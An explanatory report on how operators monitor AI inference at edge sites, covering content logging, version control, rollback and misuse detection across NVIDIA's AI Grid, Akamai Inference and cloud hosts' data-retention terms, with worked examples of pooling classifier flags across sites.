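# Monitoring and incident response for AI inference at thousands of edge sites

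## Edge inference, its owners and the four tasks

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer a request. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, and inference uses those weights to process each question, image or voice clip. Most inference happens in a fairly small number of very large data centres. Telecom companies and content delivery networks (companies such as Akamai, which keep copies of websites and video close to viewers) have started to run some of it in the telephone exchanges, mobile switching offices and delivery nodes they already own. These small computing locations near users are called edge sites, and the company that owns and runs the hardware at a site is its operator.

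Operators have decades of practice running software at thousands of small sites, detecting failures and fixing them remotely. AI models make this harder because a model can produce bad output while every machine is working normally. Also, the company that runs the machines is often neither the one that made the model nor the one whose customers use it.

### One request, from a phone and back

In March 2026 the American cable company Comcast announced on Business Wire a trial of an AI "front desk" for small businesses that greets customers, answers questions and manages appointments. Suppose someone uses it from a phone to ask whether a dental practice has a free slot on Thursday. The question travels over the mobile or broadband link into the operator's network. The control plane, the central software that decides what runs at each site and where each request goes, sends it to an edge site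 that has the right model loaded and spare capacity. Serving software at the site adds the practice's standing instructions, such as its opening hours, and passes the combined text, the prompt, to the model. The model runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and writes its answer a fragment at a time. A safety filter may check the answer before it goes back to the phone.

The model supplier is the company that trained the model or released its weights. In Comcast's trial, that is the start-up Personal AI. Its voice agents complete the whole trip in under half a second, Atri reports in *NVIDIA, Telecom Leaders Build AI Grids to Optimize Inference on Distributed Networks*, a post for the chipmaker NVIDIA.

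Afterwards the site has some telemetry, meaning measurements of its own operation such as errors, delay and load, without the text of prompts or outputs. It may also have a content log, which stores the model's prompts and outputs. If the model offers the caller an appointment that does not exist, the telemetry still shows a quick answer, no error and normal load. The mistake is discovered only when someone reads the content log or a patient calls to complain. But the content log also contains a lot of information that patients would rather nobody kept, and the operator may have promised not to keep it.

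### Who holds what

Most people use AI through a centralised service. One company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, holds the user accounts, receives the prompts, keeps the weights and controls the servers, whether it owns or rents them. When its staff see a user asking for help with a phishing campaign, they can review that user's other prompts, close the account, tighten a filter and put a corrected model on every server without needing another company's permission.

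At the edge, one company sometimes still holds all these powers. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian operator, is linking its central AI data centre to edge sites around the country to run Sahabat-AI, its Bahasa Indonesia platform, which the public uses through a phone app. Indosat controls the accounts, the prompts, the model and the hardware, so it can do whatever the centralised company can do, but it must do it across more machines and sites.

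Comcast's front desk splits them between two companies, because Comcast hosts Personal AI's model. The prompts pass through Comcast's servers and Personal AI's software. Personal AI's product includes a "memory platform", so it presumably stores some of what callers said, and the contract has to settle who may read it. Comcast can stop the service immediately but can't fix it. Personal AI can produce a corrected model, but callers get it only once somebody with access to Comcast's servers installs it.

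The split goes further when a tenant brings the model. A tenant is a customer that runs its application, and sometimes its own model, on the operator's hardware. It might take an open-weight model, which anyone may download, fine-tune it by training it a little further for a particular job, and rent machines near its users. Akamai (2026) advertises access to such fine-tuned models across its edge network. AT&T's customers have begun to ask for local instances to run their models on, according to Fierce Network's *The telco edge opportunity is real(ly complicated)*, though AT&T has not yet made this a product. Here the tenant reads the prompts and picks the model version. The operator sees traffic, power draw and processor load, and can cut the tenant off, but it ordinarily does not read the prompts and may not know which model is running. The supplier that released the weights may not know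 that the tenant exists.

The table shows the usual arrangement, which contracts can change. Whoever controls a machine can in principle read what passes through its memory unless hardware encryption prevents it.

| Arrangement | Who can see prompts | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised service | The model company | The model company | The model company |
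| Operator runs everything | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| Operator hosts another company's model | Operator, supplier or both, by contract | The supplier makes the new version, the operator installs it | The operator; the supplier only if it has access to the servers |
| Tenant runs an open-weight model | The tenant | The tenant | The tenant; the operator, by cutting the tenant off |

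Four tasks depend on these powers. Misuse detection means spotting people who use a model for purposes such as fraud, malware or harassment. It works far better when the investigator can connect a prompt to an account and to that account's other prompts. Output logging means keeping a record of what the model wrote, so that someone can later find out what went wrong and whom it affected. Version control means deciding and knowing which model release runs at each site. A release here is everything that determines the model's behaviour: the weights, numerical precision, serving software, prompt template, settings and safety filters. Rollback means returning sites to an earlier release that worked.

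A centralised company can do all four tasks on its own authority for everyone who uses its model. A tenant can do all four only for its own users, and if it is careless or is itself misusing the model, no other company is well placed to step in. The operator can observe every tenant but ordinarily can't read the prompts and responses. The supplier probably knows the model's weaknesses best, but it can neither observe the tenants nor read that text.

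### What is running and what operators have announced

The largest number in circulation is NVIDIA's. Atri counts about 100,000 telecom network data centres worldwide, in regional hubs, mobile switching offices and central offices (the American name for telephone exchanges), with enough spare power for more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity "over time". Very few of these buildings run AI models for customers. The power estimate also looks generous, at about a megawatt per building. Charter, the cable company behind the Spectrum brand, cites "hundreds of megawatts" across more than 1,000 edge data centres and hubs, or a few hundred kilowatts each.

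Spectrum's 1,000 sites exist, and *Telcos Monetizing Digital Fabric for AI*, Washburn's (2026) review of the field for the research firm Omdia, notes that they predate the NVIDIA partnership. But Charter has been using them to demonstrate film animation, in which artists render computer-generated scenes on GPUs close to the studio. This work runs on the same processors as inference but is mostly not inference, and it involves no conversation to monitor. In April 2026 Spectrum was still only considering conversational AI.

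Akamai has more than 4,400 edge locations, but the equipment it describes there is for caching and for serverless computing (short programs that run on demand). It puts its large GPU clusters in the core of its network. When the service launched in October 2025, the GPUs were in 17 of the more than 700 cities that Akamai's network reached, according to Fierce Network's *Akamai gears up for edge AI with new inference cloud*; Washburn gives 20 as the initial target. Akamai said in March 2026 that it was rolling out "thousands" of GPUs, but that need not mean many sites. A separate announcement by Akamai (2026) describes one customer's cluster of several thousand GPUs in a single data centre.

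Akamai plans to use semantic caching at the edge, which means reusing a stored answer when a new question means much the same as an old one. After an operator withdraws a model, a site with no GPU could therefore keep serving that model's answers until someone clears the cache, even though the site runs no model itself.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed $11.6 billion over seven years in Akamai's biggest AI contract. *Akamai shares jump more than 20% on $11.6B Anthropic computing deal* (Riley, 2026) reports that the agreement centres on work for ordinary central processors. The contract is weak evidence about edge inference either way, and it does not show that Anthropic's Claude models run at Akamai's edge sites.

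Elsewhere, operators are running trials. Comcast has about 200 edge locations that could house GPUs, ABI Research reports, and AT&T has extended a six-month pilot in Dallas to municipalities and transport departments. AT&T also has a pilot with an industrial firm in Louisiana that covers site surveillance and licence plate reading. T-Mobile's pilots include traffic management and power line inspection. Several European operators joined them in October 2026, though not all of their work is at the edge. Le Maistre (2026), in *Nvidia boasts greater AI-RAN and AI factory traction with telcos*, reports that Telecom Italia and Fastweb + Vodafone are adding "AI factories", which are large central installations, while Deutsche Telekom, Elisa, Orange and BT are advancing with AI-RAN, which runs AI on the same computers as the mobile radio network. Blackman (2026), in *Bullish Nvidia proclaims AI-RAN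 work with Nokia as EMEA telcos pile in*, counts nine more operators in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that are working on distributed AI infrastructure.

Based on these figures, the edge sites that serve AI models to outside customers probably number in the dozens, perhaps the low hundreds, and nothing here supports a figure in the thousands.

### How much inference will move

Operators made the same bet about five years ago, when they began to market "multi-access edge computing", small data centres inside the network for applications that could not tolerate delay. Washburn reports that the demand never came. According to STL Partners' *Strategies for telco infrastructure in an AI world*, KDDI in Japan and Bell Canada had not expanded their edge sites since 2022 by the time inference revived their interest.

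Many telecom operators doubt that most inference will run at their own sites. Omdia's *Telco Edge Computing Survey 2025*, published that November, covered operators in the United States, Britain and Germany. Only 15% of them ranked the far edge as the place where most inference will happen, and 11% chose the near edge, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Is the “far edge” a bridge to far to cross*. Omdia's far edge includes cell sites, aggregation hubs and exchange offices, and its near edge includes central offices, cable headends and large telecom data centres. Since an exchange and a central office are more or less the same building, the combined 26% is probably more reliable than either figure alone. Operators expected most inference to run on users' own devices and on business premises, where an operator may have even less to monitor.

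In remarks reproduced by IEEE ComSoc, AT&T vice-president Yigal Elbaz accepts that computing power will spread to every metropolitan area but doubts that saving one or two milliseconds justifies extending it to the far edge. AT&T has ruled out GPUs at cell sites for now and is concentrating on regional data centres.

NVIDIA's own measurements, which Washburn reproduces, partly support him. For a voice assistant on an uncongested network, distributed inference cut the delay by 54 milliseconds, or 13%, which implies a total of about 415 milliseconds for the centralised version. People in conversation tolerate about 300 to 500 milliseconds. Most of the delay comes from the model's computation, so a smaller model would help more than a nearer one. Throughput is the better argument for the edge in those measurements. With a fixed limit on delay, the distributed system handled 2.1 times the load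 of the centralised one in ordinary conditions and 4.1 times in a burst, because the time it saved on the network was available for queuing and computing. The benefit is lower cost under heavy use, which matters more to an operator with many users than to one running a pilot.

People disagree more sharply about robots. ABI Research notes that some applications in robotics, machine vision and autonomous driving need an answer within about a millisecond. That would require a computer at most one network hop away. Fran Heeran of the software company Red Hat thinks anything so critical belongs on the device, and calls putting a car's driving logic anywhere but in the car "madness". Joe Constantine of Ericsson still expects humanoid robots to need edge computing. Fierce Network supports his view by pointing out that a $40,000 GPU is hard to fit into a $20,000 humanoid. Who is right depends on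 how quickly cheap, cool-running chips improve, and none of them has a deployed fleet to offer as evidence.

In *Distributed inference*, written for the GSMA, the operators' trade body, Powell and Hatt argue for edge inference on grounds other than speed. They say it saves energy on transport and cooling (an enterprise that keeps 30% of its traffic at the edge could use about 20% less energy) and keeps sensitive data inside national borders. The point about borders is serious and explains Indosat's project well, but it doesn't require thousands of sites, since a single data centre in the right country would be enough.

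Even the network vendor 1Finity concedes that better radio performance alone will not pay for AI-RAN, and it advises operators to sell idle capacity to businesses (de Looper, 2026, *1Finity*). Omdia regards the headline revenue figures as ceilings and expects income to trail capacity for years (Kendall, 2026, *Building the AI backbone, waiting on the AI billions*). In late October, *Telcos doing telco things* (Blackman, 2026) still called the business case "hazy".

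If Elbaz is right, an operator will run a few dozen metropolitan sites, most of which an engineer could drive to. If NVIDIA is right, there will be thousands of sites, many without staff, and the operator will have to do everything remotely. The ownership problem is the same in both cases, because a tenant's model is equally opaque to the operator however many sites it runs on.

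## What published AI grid designs monitor

NVIDIA's *AI Grid Documentation* (March 2026) describes a reference design for the servers, networks and software that an operator needs to run AI at many sites. Akamai calls its network the first global-scale implementation of AI Grid, and since October 2026 it has also offered open-weight models through a service called Akamai Inference. The details both companies have published show that when something goes wrong, an operator could find out a lot about its machines but very little about what the models write.

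### Deployment and lost heartbeats

To run a model on a grid, a tenant gets an account from the operator and submits a deployment request. In NVIDIA's *AI Grid Control Plane Design*, a program called the orchestrator translates the request into specific needs such as GPUs, arranges the network connections and starts the model on suitable machines. It also tracks which clusters of machines are healthy, how much spare capacity they have and how much each tenant may use. The orchestrator often runs on Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for managing software across many computers.

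It also holds a "desired state", a list of what should be running. Every server sends the orchestrator a heartbeat, a short signal repeated at regular intervals. If the heartbeats stop, the orchestrator treats the server as failed, compares what is still running with the list, and replaces the missing copy of the model with a new one on another server. The new server has to load the weights before it can answer requests, so any remaining copies have to handle the traffic until then.

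Starting a replacement is a good remedy for a dead server, but it also keeps a bad model running. If a server whose model invents dental appointments dies from a failed power supply, the orchestrator starts the same faulty release somewhere else, because that release is still on the list. A missing heartbeat may mean that the server has died, or only that it has lost its connection to the control plane and is still answering users nearby. In the second case, the orchestrator starts a replacement and the grid has two copies, one of which the operator can neither observe nor update.

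### A request on its way to the GPU

A user's request normally goes first to a global load balancer, which picks a site. The balancer ranks sites by criteria the operator sets, usually including the number of open connections and how busy the processors are, and can do this without reading the text of the request.

The language-model router reads the prompt. NVIDIA calls the control plane's ability to assess a request's intent, context and complexity "prompt awareness". The router can then send a question about opening hours to a small machine and a hard reasoning problem to a large cluster. The control plane also applies each tenant's location rules at this point, so a hospital's prompts can stay in the country. The router may also answer from a semantic cache.

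Dynamo, NVIDIA's serving software, can split the work between GPUs that process the prompt and GPUs that write the answer. It also tries to send each request to a GPU that already holds the intermediate results for the same opening text, which saves computing them again. Because Dynamo has to handle the whole prompt and answer, it is the natural place to log their content.

NVIDIA promises that routing decisions are "fully auditable", which means only that someone can find out later why a request went to one machine and not another. NVIDIA's *Request Trace Reference* describes a development version of Dynamo that adds an optional record of these decisions, listing the score the software calculated for each eligible machine. Good routing records would help an operator show that the hospital's prompts never left the country, but not find out whether the hospital got a correct answer. NVIDIA's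 *Audit Logging* also uses "audit" in a limited sense. It covers a tool that isolates faulty servers and logs the changes it makes to the cluster, with a time, a component name and a result code.

None of the four technical pages of NVIDIA's AI Grid design specifies misuse detection, content logs or a way to return a model to an earlier release. The *AI Grid Hardware Reference Design* covers servers and switches. The *AI Grid Software Reference Design* includes a security layer, but only as one item in the basic infrastructure beneath the models. The *Overview* promises that applications will "behave identically" in a central data centre and at an edge node. This would be very useful to an investigator if true, but the design includes no test for it.

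These gaps may not be oversights, since NVIDIA leaves the control planes to certified software partners, who could add what is missing. One partner, Spectro Cloud, sells a platform called PaletteAI. According to Spectro Cloud's *Operationalizing the AI Grid* (2026), the platform uses an operating system that cannot drift from a known-good configuration. This provides version control for the operating system, though not for the models that run on it, and rules out a common source of trouble at remote sites. An administrator sets policies, and the AI teams deploy models within them. Spectro Cloud also lists "AI-driven anomaly detection" among operators' needs, but for protecting infrastructure and subscriber data. It describes no check on what tenants ask the models to do and no log of the answers, though other partners may offer more.

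NVIDIA's Inference Reference Architecture, a separate and longer design for companies that rent out GPU clusters, goes further. It specifies stable identifiers that connect each request to a tenant, endpoint, model, server and GPU. Before recommending a new model, the team preparing it is supposed to document an accuracy test, a check on where the files came from and a rollback path. All of this would be valuable at the edge, but the live measurements are still counts, delays, errors, queue lengths and hardware faults, and none measures whether answers are true or harmful. The architecture also lists unresolved decisions, including who is responsible for "canary" testing of GPU software, in which a few machines receive an update before the others.

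### What the serving software can record

Operators can get a content log from Dynamo. NVIDIA's *Request Trace Reference* describes the options, and the defaults matter because many engineers will keep them.

Tracing is off until someone turns it on. By default, it then records when each request arrived, how long the prompt and answer were and, where available, which machine did the work. It doesn't store the prompt itself, only hashes, which are numbers computed from successive blocks of the text. An investigator can't simply read the prompt back from its hashes. One who already has the exact prompt could in principle compute its hashes and search for a match, but changing a single word near the beginning would alter every hash from that point on.

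Dynamo stores the full text of each eligible chat request and its answer only if a further setting is turned on. If the request fails or the user cancels it, the record has no answer, even if the user has already seen part of one. The example record identifies the model by the name the client sent, "my-model", so two sites running different weights under that name could produce records that look the same.

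Dynamo keeps serving users when logging fails. If any log destination is unavailable at startup, Dynamo starts none of them and writes an error message. When an upload to cloud storage finally fails, Dynamo drops that batch of records and keeps no copy on disk to retry later. This is the right choice for most businesses, since a dental practice, for example, would rather have a working telephone than a complete archive. But a site can look healthy for weeks while keeping no content log, unless someone has set an alarm for the error message.

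The defaults do not guarantee privacy either. Dynamo can copy certain request headers, the labels that software attaches to a request, into the ordinary trace without removing sensitive values, so NVIDIA warns against putting credentials or prompt text in those headers. An earlier version also let an operator force logging when the client had asked for no storage, as a test in the source code published in Docs.rs' *dynamo-llm 1.1.0* confirms.

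### Akamai's inference service

*Akamai launches AI inference & agent sandbox tools* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Akamai Inference launched with 12 open-weight models, ranging from 8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). They include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4, and customers can also bring their own fine-tuned models. A customer can use a shared endpoint, where many customers' requests go to the same pool of GPUs, or a private endpoint on GPUs reserved for that customer.

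On its product page, Akamai promises "zero data retention", meaning that it does not store prompts or responses or train models on them. The same page advertises audit logging "for control plane operations and inference calls (limited availability)". If Akamai keeps no text, the log of inference calls presumably contains the time, the customer's key, the model's name and perhaps the length of the answer. Akamai uses "limited availability" for the stage after the current beta, so a customer that signs up today may not have the feature yet.

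Akamai's logs of control-plane activity are further along. When Akamai introduced them in December 2025, they covered logins, firewalls, virtual machines, storage and a few other services, but not inference, according to its *Audit logs now in Limited Availability* (2025). They became generally available in July 2026. Kapoor (2026), in *Akamai Cloud Pulse Audit Logs Are Generally Available*, explains that Akamai streams the logs to storage the customer chooses, and that the customer can make them impossible to overwrite. An investigator could use them to see that a particular employee changed a server's configuration at 2 a.m. But the customer has to set up the destination, and a customer who does so only after an incident will probably find no record of the incident there.

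Other hosts of open-weight models have made similar promises with different exceptions. According to DeepInfra's *Data Privacy*, the company keeps the request number, cost and sampling settings, which control the randomness of an answer, but generally not the content. In FriendliAI's *Zero data retention*, the default is the same as Akamai's, but customers with a dedicated endpoint can choose to have their content logged. This seems better for an edge network because it leaves the decision with the company that owes its users an explanation, without forcing everyone else to keep records they don't want.

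Akamai's semantic caching at the edge, which IDC (2026) also describes, seems to conflict with zero retention, because a cached answer is a retained output. Akamai Inference may leave the cache off, or customers may have to request it, but the product page does not mention caching. A customer with confidential prompts should get written confirmation of whether outputs are cached.

Akamai sells filtering as a separate product. Its *Firewall for AI* inspects prompts for attempts to get round a model's restrictions and inspects answers for toxic content or leaked data. It works with any model, wherever the model runs, but customers have to set it up. Akamai's *Protect your AI apps* tells them to create a configuration, choose what to detect and link it to their website, or to call the filter from their own software if the application runs elsewhere. Customers buy the filter to protect their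 applications from users, so a tenant that is producing scam messages has no reason to buy it.

### After a complaint

Suppose a patient says a dental practice's AI receptionist told him to stop taking his blood thinner before an extraction. The practice wants to know whether this happened, why, and whether other patients got the same advice. The table compares how the operator's records could help, assuming that Akamai's logging of inference calls has become available.

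| Question | Dynamo, default trace switched on | Dynamo, full text also switched on | Akamai Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was the request? | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| What did the patient ask and the model answer? | No | Yes, but no answer if the request failed | No |
| Which release was running? | Only by comparison with deployment records | The model's name; the rest from deployment records | Probably the model's name |
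| Did other patients get the same advice? | No | Yes, by searching the answers | No |

These records may not identify the patient. Akamai's customer is the practice or its software supplier, so a log of calls would contain that customer's key rather than the caller's name. The best evidence is probably in the application, if its owner kept transcripts. Akamai's promise does not stop a customer from keeping its own copy.

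The cause of the bad advice is harder to establish than its wording. Akamai lets customers connect their own databases, and an application like this often looks up a document and adds it to the prompt. If the practice's leaflet contained the bad advice, a different model would probably have repeated it. The investigator needs the complete prompt to tell whether the advice came from the leaflet or the model, and the patient can supply only his half of the conversation.

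Asking the model the same question again gives weak evidence about the earlier answer. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a correct answer today doesn't show that yesterday's was correct. The test is more informative with the original release and the original settings, which is a reason to keep those settings, as DeepInfra does. On a shared endpoint, Akamai handles what it calls model lifecycle management. Lagonsin reports that customers with dedicated GPU clusters control the model version and decide when to retire it, so they have a much better chance of repeating the test with the original release.

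### The router as a checking point

The router looks like a good place to check for misuse. It already reads prompts before the GPU does any work, and many tenants' traffic may pass through it. An operator could change a rule there once instead of asking each tenant to change its application. A router that stores answers for reuse must also receive them, so it could check answers as well as prompts.

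Zuplo makes a commercial gateway, a program that stands between an application and the services it calls. Zuplo's *Security & Validation* describes a setting that sends each prompt to Akamai's filter before the model receives it, and then sends the model's answer to the filter too. According to Zuplo's *AI Security*, the gateway can remove sensitive details, reject the prompt, or let it through and log an alert. The alert shows investigators that a rule was triggered, even where nobody keeps full conversations.

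The operator also has to decide what happens when the filter fails. By default, Zuplo blocks the request and returns an error, but it can be set to let the request through uninspected. Blocking is sensible for one application. At a router that serves hundreds of sites, blocking would turn a filter fault into an outage for all of them, while allowing requests through would leave all of them unchecked. An operator could reasonably block requests for some services and allow them for others, but it should decide beforehand.

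Rating a prompt's difficulty also doesn't show whether the prompt is harmful. A request for a polite email asking bank customers to confirm their details is short and easy, so the router would send it to a small machine. The request could come from a bank or a fraudster, and usually only the account's other activity would show which. To screen for harm, the operator would need a second classifier, which would slightly delay every request, and in many cases the tenant's permission. If the operator's contract forbids it to inspect content, a router that analyses the intent of every prompt may already breach that contract.

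A larger weakness is that some traffic never reaches the router. NVIDIA describes cameras that stream video to a nearby site, where models analyse the footage and send only alerts and metadata to a central system. No prompt passes through a language-model router, and central staff receive an alert without the footage that might show it to be wrong. Tenants with their own GPUs can also bypass the router, since their applications can call their own servers directly. They may have rented machines at the edge to avoid such a detour.

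An operator could close part of this gap by making the router the only way into a tenant's machines. However, the router still could not read text that the tenant encrypts between its application and its model. A tenant that wanted to write 100,000 phishing emails overnight could also run the requesting program on the same server as the model, so that no request would cross the operator's network.

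## Misuse detection when another company runs the model

Anthropic sells its Claude models through several other companies' cloud platforms, including Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI (now called the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform). Customers of these two have accounts with Amazon or Google and send their prompts to that company's machines. This arrangement is the nearest working precedent for a telecom operator that hosts another company's model. It is a better guide to contracts than to logistics, because a cloud company runs a few dozen large regions, while an edge operator may one day run thousands of small sites.

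### What the cloud companies keep

The strictest terms cover Anthropic's most capable models. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only approved partners may use it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists both models and their later versions, and by default requires that prompts and outputs be stored for at least 30 days on every platform that sells the models.

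Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs Bedrock, has already changed how it meets this requirement. With earlier models, prompts and outputs stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). When Fable 5 launched, AWS told customers they had to let it pass their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which required human review as well as 30-day retention. By October, AWS had replaced this arrangement. Under its *Data retention* terms, AWS does any human review itself and shares no content with model suppliers. It keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it after the answers are sent. AWS staff may read what a classifier flags, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic can therefore make monitoring a condition of sale without reading anything itself.

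AWS enforces the condition in software. If a customer has chosen zero retention and calls Fable 5 anyway, Bedrock rejects the request. An edge operator could copy this almost unchanged by having its control plane block a tenant's requests to a restricted model until the tenant accepts the storage terms. AWS customers choose the setting region by region, which is tolerable with a few dozen regions but unworkable with a thousand sites, so an edge operator should not copy that part.

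Google gives the supplier more access. Under the terms in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google logs every prompt and response for the Fable and Mythos models, and for OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Automated tools run by Google and the suppliers search these logs for abuse. Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must also agree to share the data with Anthropic. Google Cloud describes this sharing as tamper-proof and "in real time", but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the data stays in Google Cloud. The two statements could both be true if Anthropic's reviewers work inside Google's systems, or one of them may be out of date. Customers with confidential prompts should ask whether their data leaves Google Cloud.

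Google's terms now set a 30-day retention period for the strongest Claude models on Google Cloud, instead of the 60 days given in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which relied on documents saved in May 2026. Google's other well-known figure, 90 days, is still right, but it applies only to prompts that a classifier has flagged, and Google by default exempts customers that have a master agreement with it. OpenAI by default keeps logs of all use of its own service for 30 days. Customers that OpenAI approves can keep their text out of those logs, and OpenAI then makes them responsible for policing their own users.

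| Service and model | What the host stores | For how long | When the supplier sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own service | Logs of all use, which may include prompts and answers | Up to 30 days by default | OpenAI is the host |
| Google Cloud, Google's ordinary models | Prompts that a classifier flags | Up to 90 days | Google is the supplier |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | In real time, by Google's account |
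| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Not at all |
| Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | Traffic that a classifier flags | Up to 30 days | Not at all |
| Bedrock, older Claude models such as Opus 4.8 | Nothing | – | Not at all |

Suspected images of child sexual abuse are an exception. AWS may store them whichever model the customer uses, and OpenAI keeps them for manual review even under zero retention.

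When they suspect other misuse, both cloud companies first ask the customer for an explanation, and may suspend its access if it does not reply or does not stop. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* also lets Google move a generally available feature to the stricter regime with only 30 days' notice.

### From one request to many accounts

The storage rules differ because investigators look for misuse in three layers: a classifier on each request, a history for each account, and links between accounts. Only the classifier can work without storing anything.

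A request classifier is usually a small model that reads one prompt, often with its answer, and scores it for categories such as fraud or malware. The serving software can then block the request, send it to a weaker model, or let it through with a flag. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards could redirect questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. That figure doesn't measure how many of those users meant harm.

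Even a quite accurate classifier that checks requests one at a time will raise mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it flags 95 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. These rates are hypothetical, but any realistic set has the same problem as long as most users are honest. An operator can block a request because of one flag, but it would be foolish to close an account without more evidence.

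An account history makes flags more useful by combining them. Anthropic gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. Each attempt may look insignificant on its own, and only the series reveals what the person is doing. A history can also protect an honest customer whose password or access key has been stolen, because the account suddenly starts behaving differently. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports such thefts among recent misuse and says they are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

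Detecting misuse can require linking accounts, because each one may look ordinary on its own. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a small company with a busy chatbot could easily reach. Distillation is also a legitimate technique, and many of the prompts were presumably ordinary coding and reasoning problems, since the companies wanted those skills, so a malware classifier would flag few of them.

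VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* mentions network addresses, payment patterns and metadata about individual researchers as the evidence connecting the accounts. It attributes 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic could connect the accounts because it held the account, payment and prompt data together. On an edge network, the operator has the network addresses and the tenants' payments, each tenant has its own users' accounts and prompts, and the supplier may have none of this data.

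On Bedrock, AWS stores only flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models, so a campaign made up of ordinary-looking prompts would leave few records. AWS stores all traffic for Fable 5, which lets it compare accounts properly, but only those on Bedrock. Anthropic cannot match them against accounts on its own platform unless AWS shares information about them.

The companies also store the least data for the models in which Anthropic has found the most misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, cyberattacks and surveillance. All but one, a distillation case, involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Bedrock stores nothing for those models. The pattern is partly due to Fable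 5 having been on sale for less than three of those nine months, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds. Still, models below the top tier are evidently good enough for fraudsters, and they are much closer to what an edge site can run.

### Two hundred requests at fifty sites

Suppose one account sends 200 borderline requests in a day to an application that runs at 50 edge sites. A borderline request is one that the classifier scores as suspicious, but not highly enough to block. The load balancer spreads the requests evenly, so each site receives about four. Each site's alarm is set at 20, so none goes off, although a central counter that totals the sites' counts shows 200.

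Lowering the local alarm to four would catch this account, and a great many innocent ones. Take an ordinary account that averages one borderline request per site per day, arriving at random. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events, gives the chance that a particular site receives four or more:

P(4 or more) = 1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.019

Each site has only a 1.9% chance of raising a false alarm, but the chance that at least one of the 50 sites does so is 1 − 0.981⁵⁰, or about 62%, for each such account every day. The account's pooled count averages 50, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a central alarm set at 100 would almost never go off by accident. The account sending 200 would trigger it around midday.

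In real traffic, borderline requests arrive in clusters, and a security firm may send hundreds a day for legitimate reasons, so the operator needs a different baseline for each kind of tenant. Pooling also works only if every site uses the same identifier for an account. Many hosts see only the tenant's access key. If a tenant has 10,000 users behind one key, the operator can't separate the 200 requests from the tenant's other traffic, even after pooling. The tenant would have to attach a user code to each request. The code can be a meaningless string, as long as each user's code is the same at every site.

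### Ways to pool the evidence

The simplest remedy is a central gateway that checks every request. It has access to the full text and every account, so it can do all three kinds of detection. But sending requests through a distant gateway adds delay, which could use up much of the 54 milliseconds that edge inference saved in NVIDIA's voice test. The operator could instead copy the text to a central service after the answer has gone out, much as AWS checks stored Fable traffic afterwards. This adds no delay, but the check comes too late to block anything. A hospital that chose a nearby site to keep its prompts in the country could not accept either version unless the central service was also in that country.

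The operator could also put a small safety classifier at each site. The classifier would read the text locally and send the centre only the account's code, the category of concern, a score and the time. The centre would keep the running totals. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which finds and masks personal details, shows roughly how small such a model can be. OpenAI says it has 1.5 billion parameters, with 50 million active at a time. At two bytes per parameter it would take up about 3 gigabytes, a modest amount for a server's GPU. The smallest model in Akamai's inference service is more than five times as large. Recognising fraud is harder than recognising a phone number, so a useful misuse classifier may have to be bigger. Every site would also have to run the same version, or the totals would mix scores that mean different things.

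Under this remedy, when the total reaches 200, investigators know the account, the category and the times, but no longer have the text. A sensible contract would let the site keep that account's flagged text from then on. OpenAI has reserved a similar right on its own service. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, and its staff may then read what the classifiers flag. Such notice is fair to honest customers, but it also warns anyone misusing the service, which is a good reason to agree on the arrangement when the contract is signed.

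The remaining option lets software search the full text for patterns while people outside the customer's company see only a summary. OpenAI announced such a system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated checks compare related interactions. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert, and the customer can see the details.

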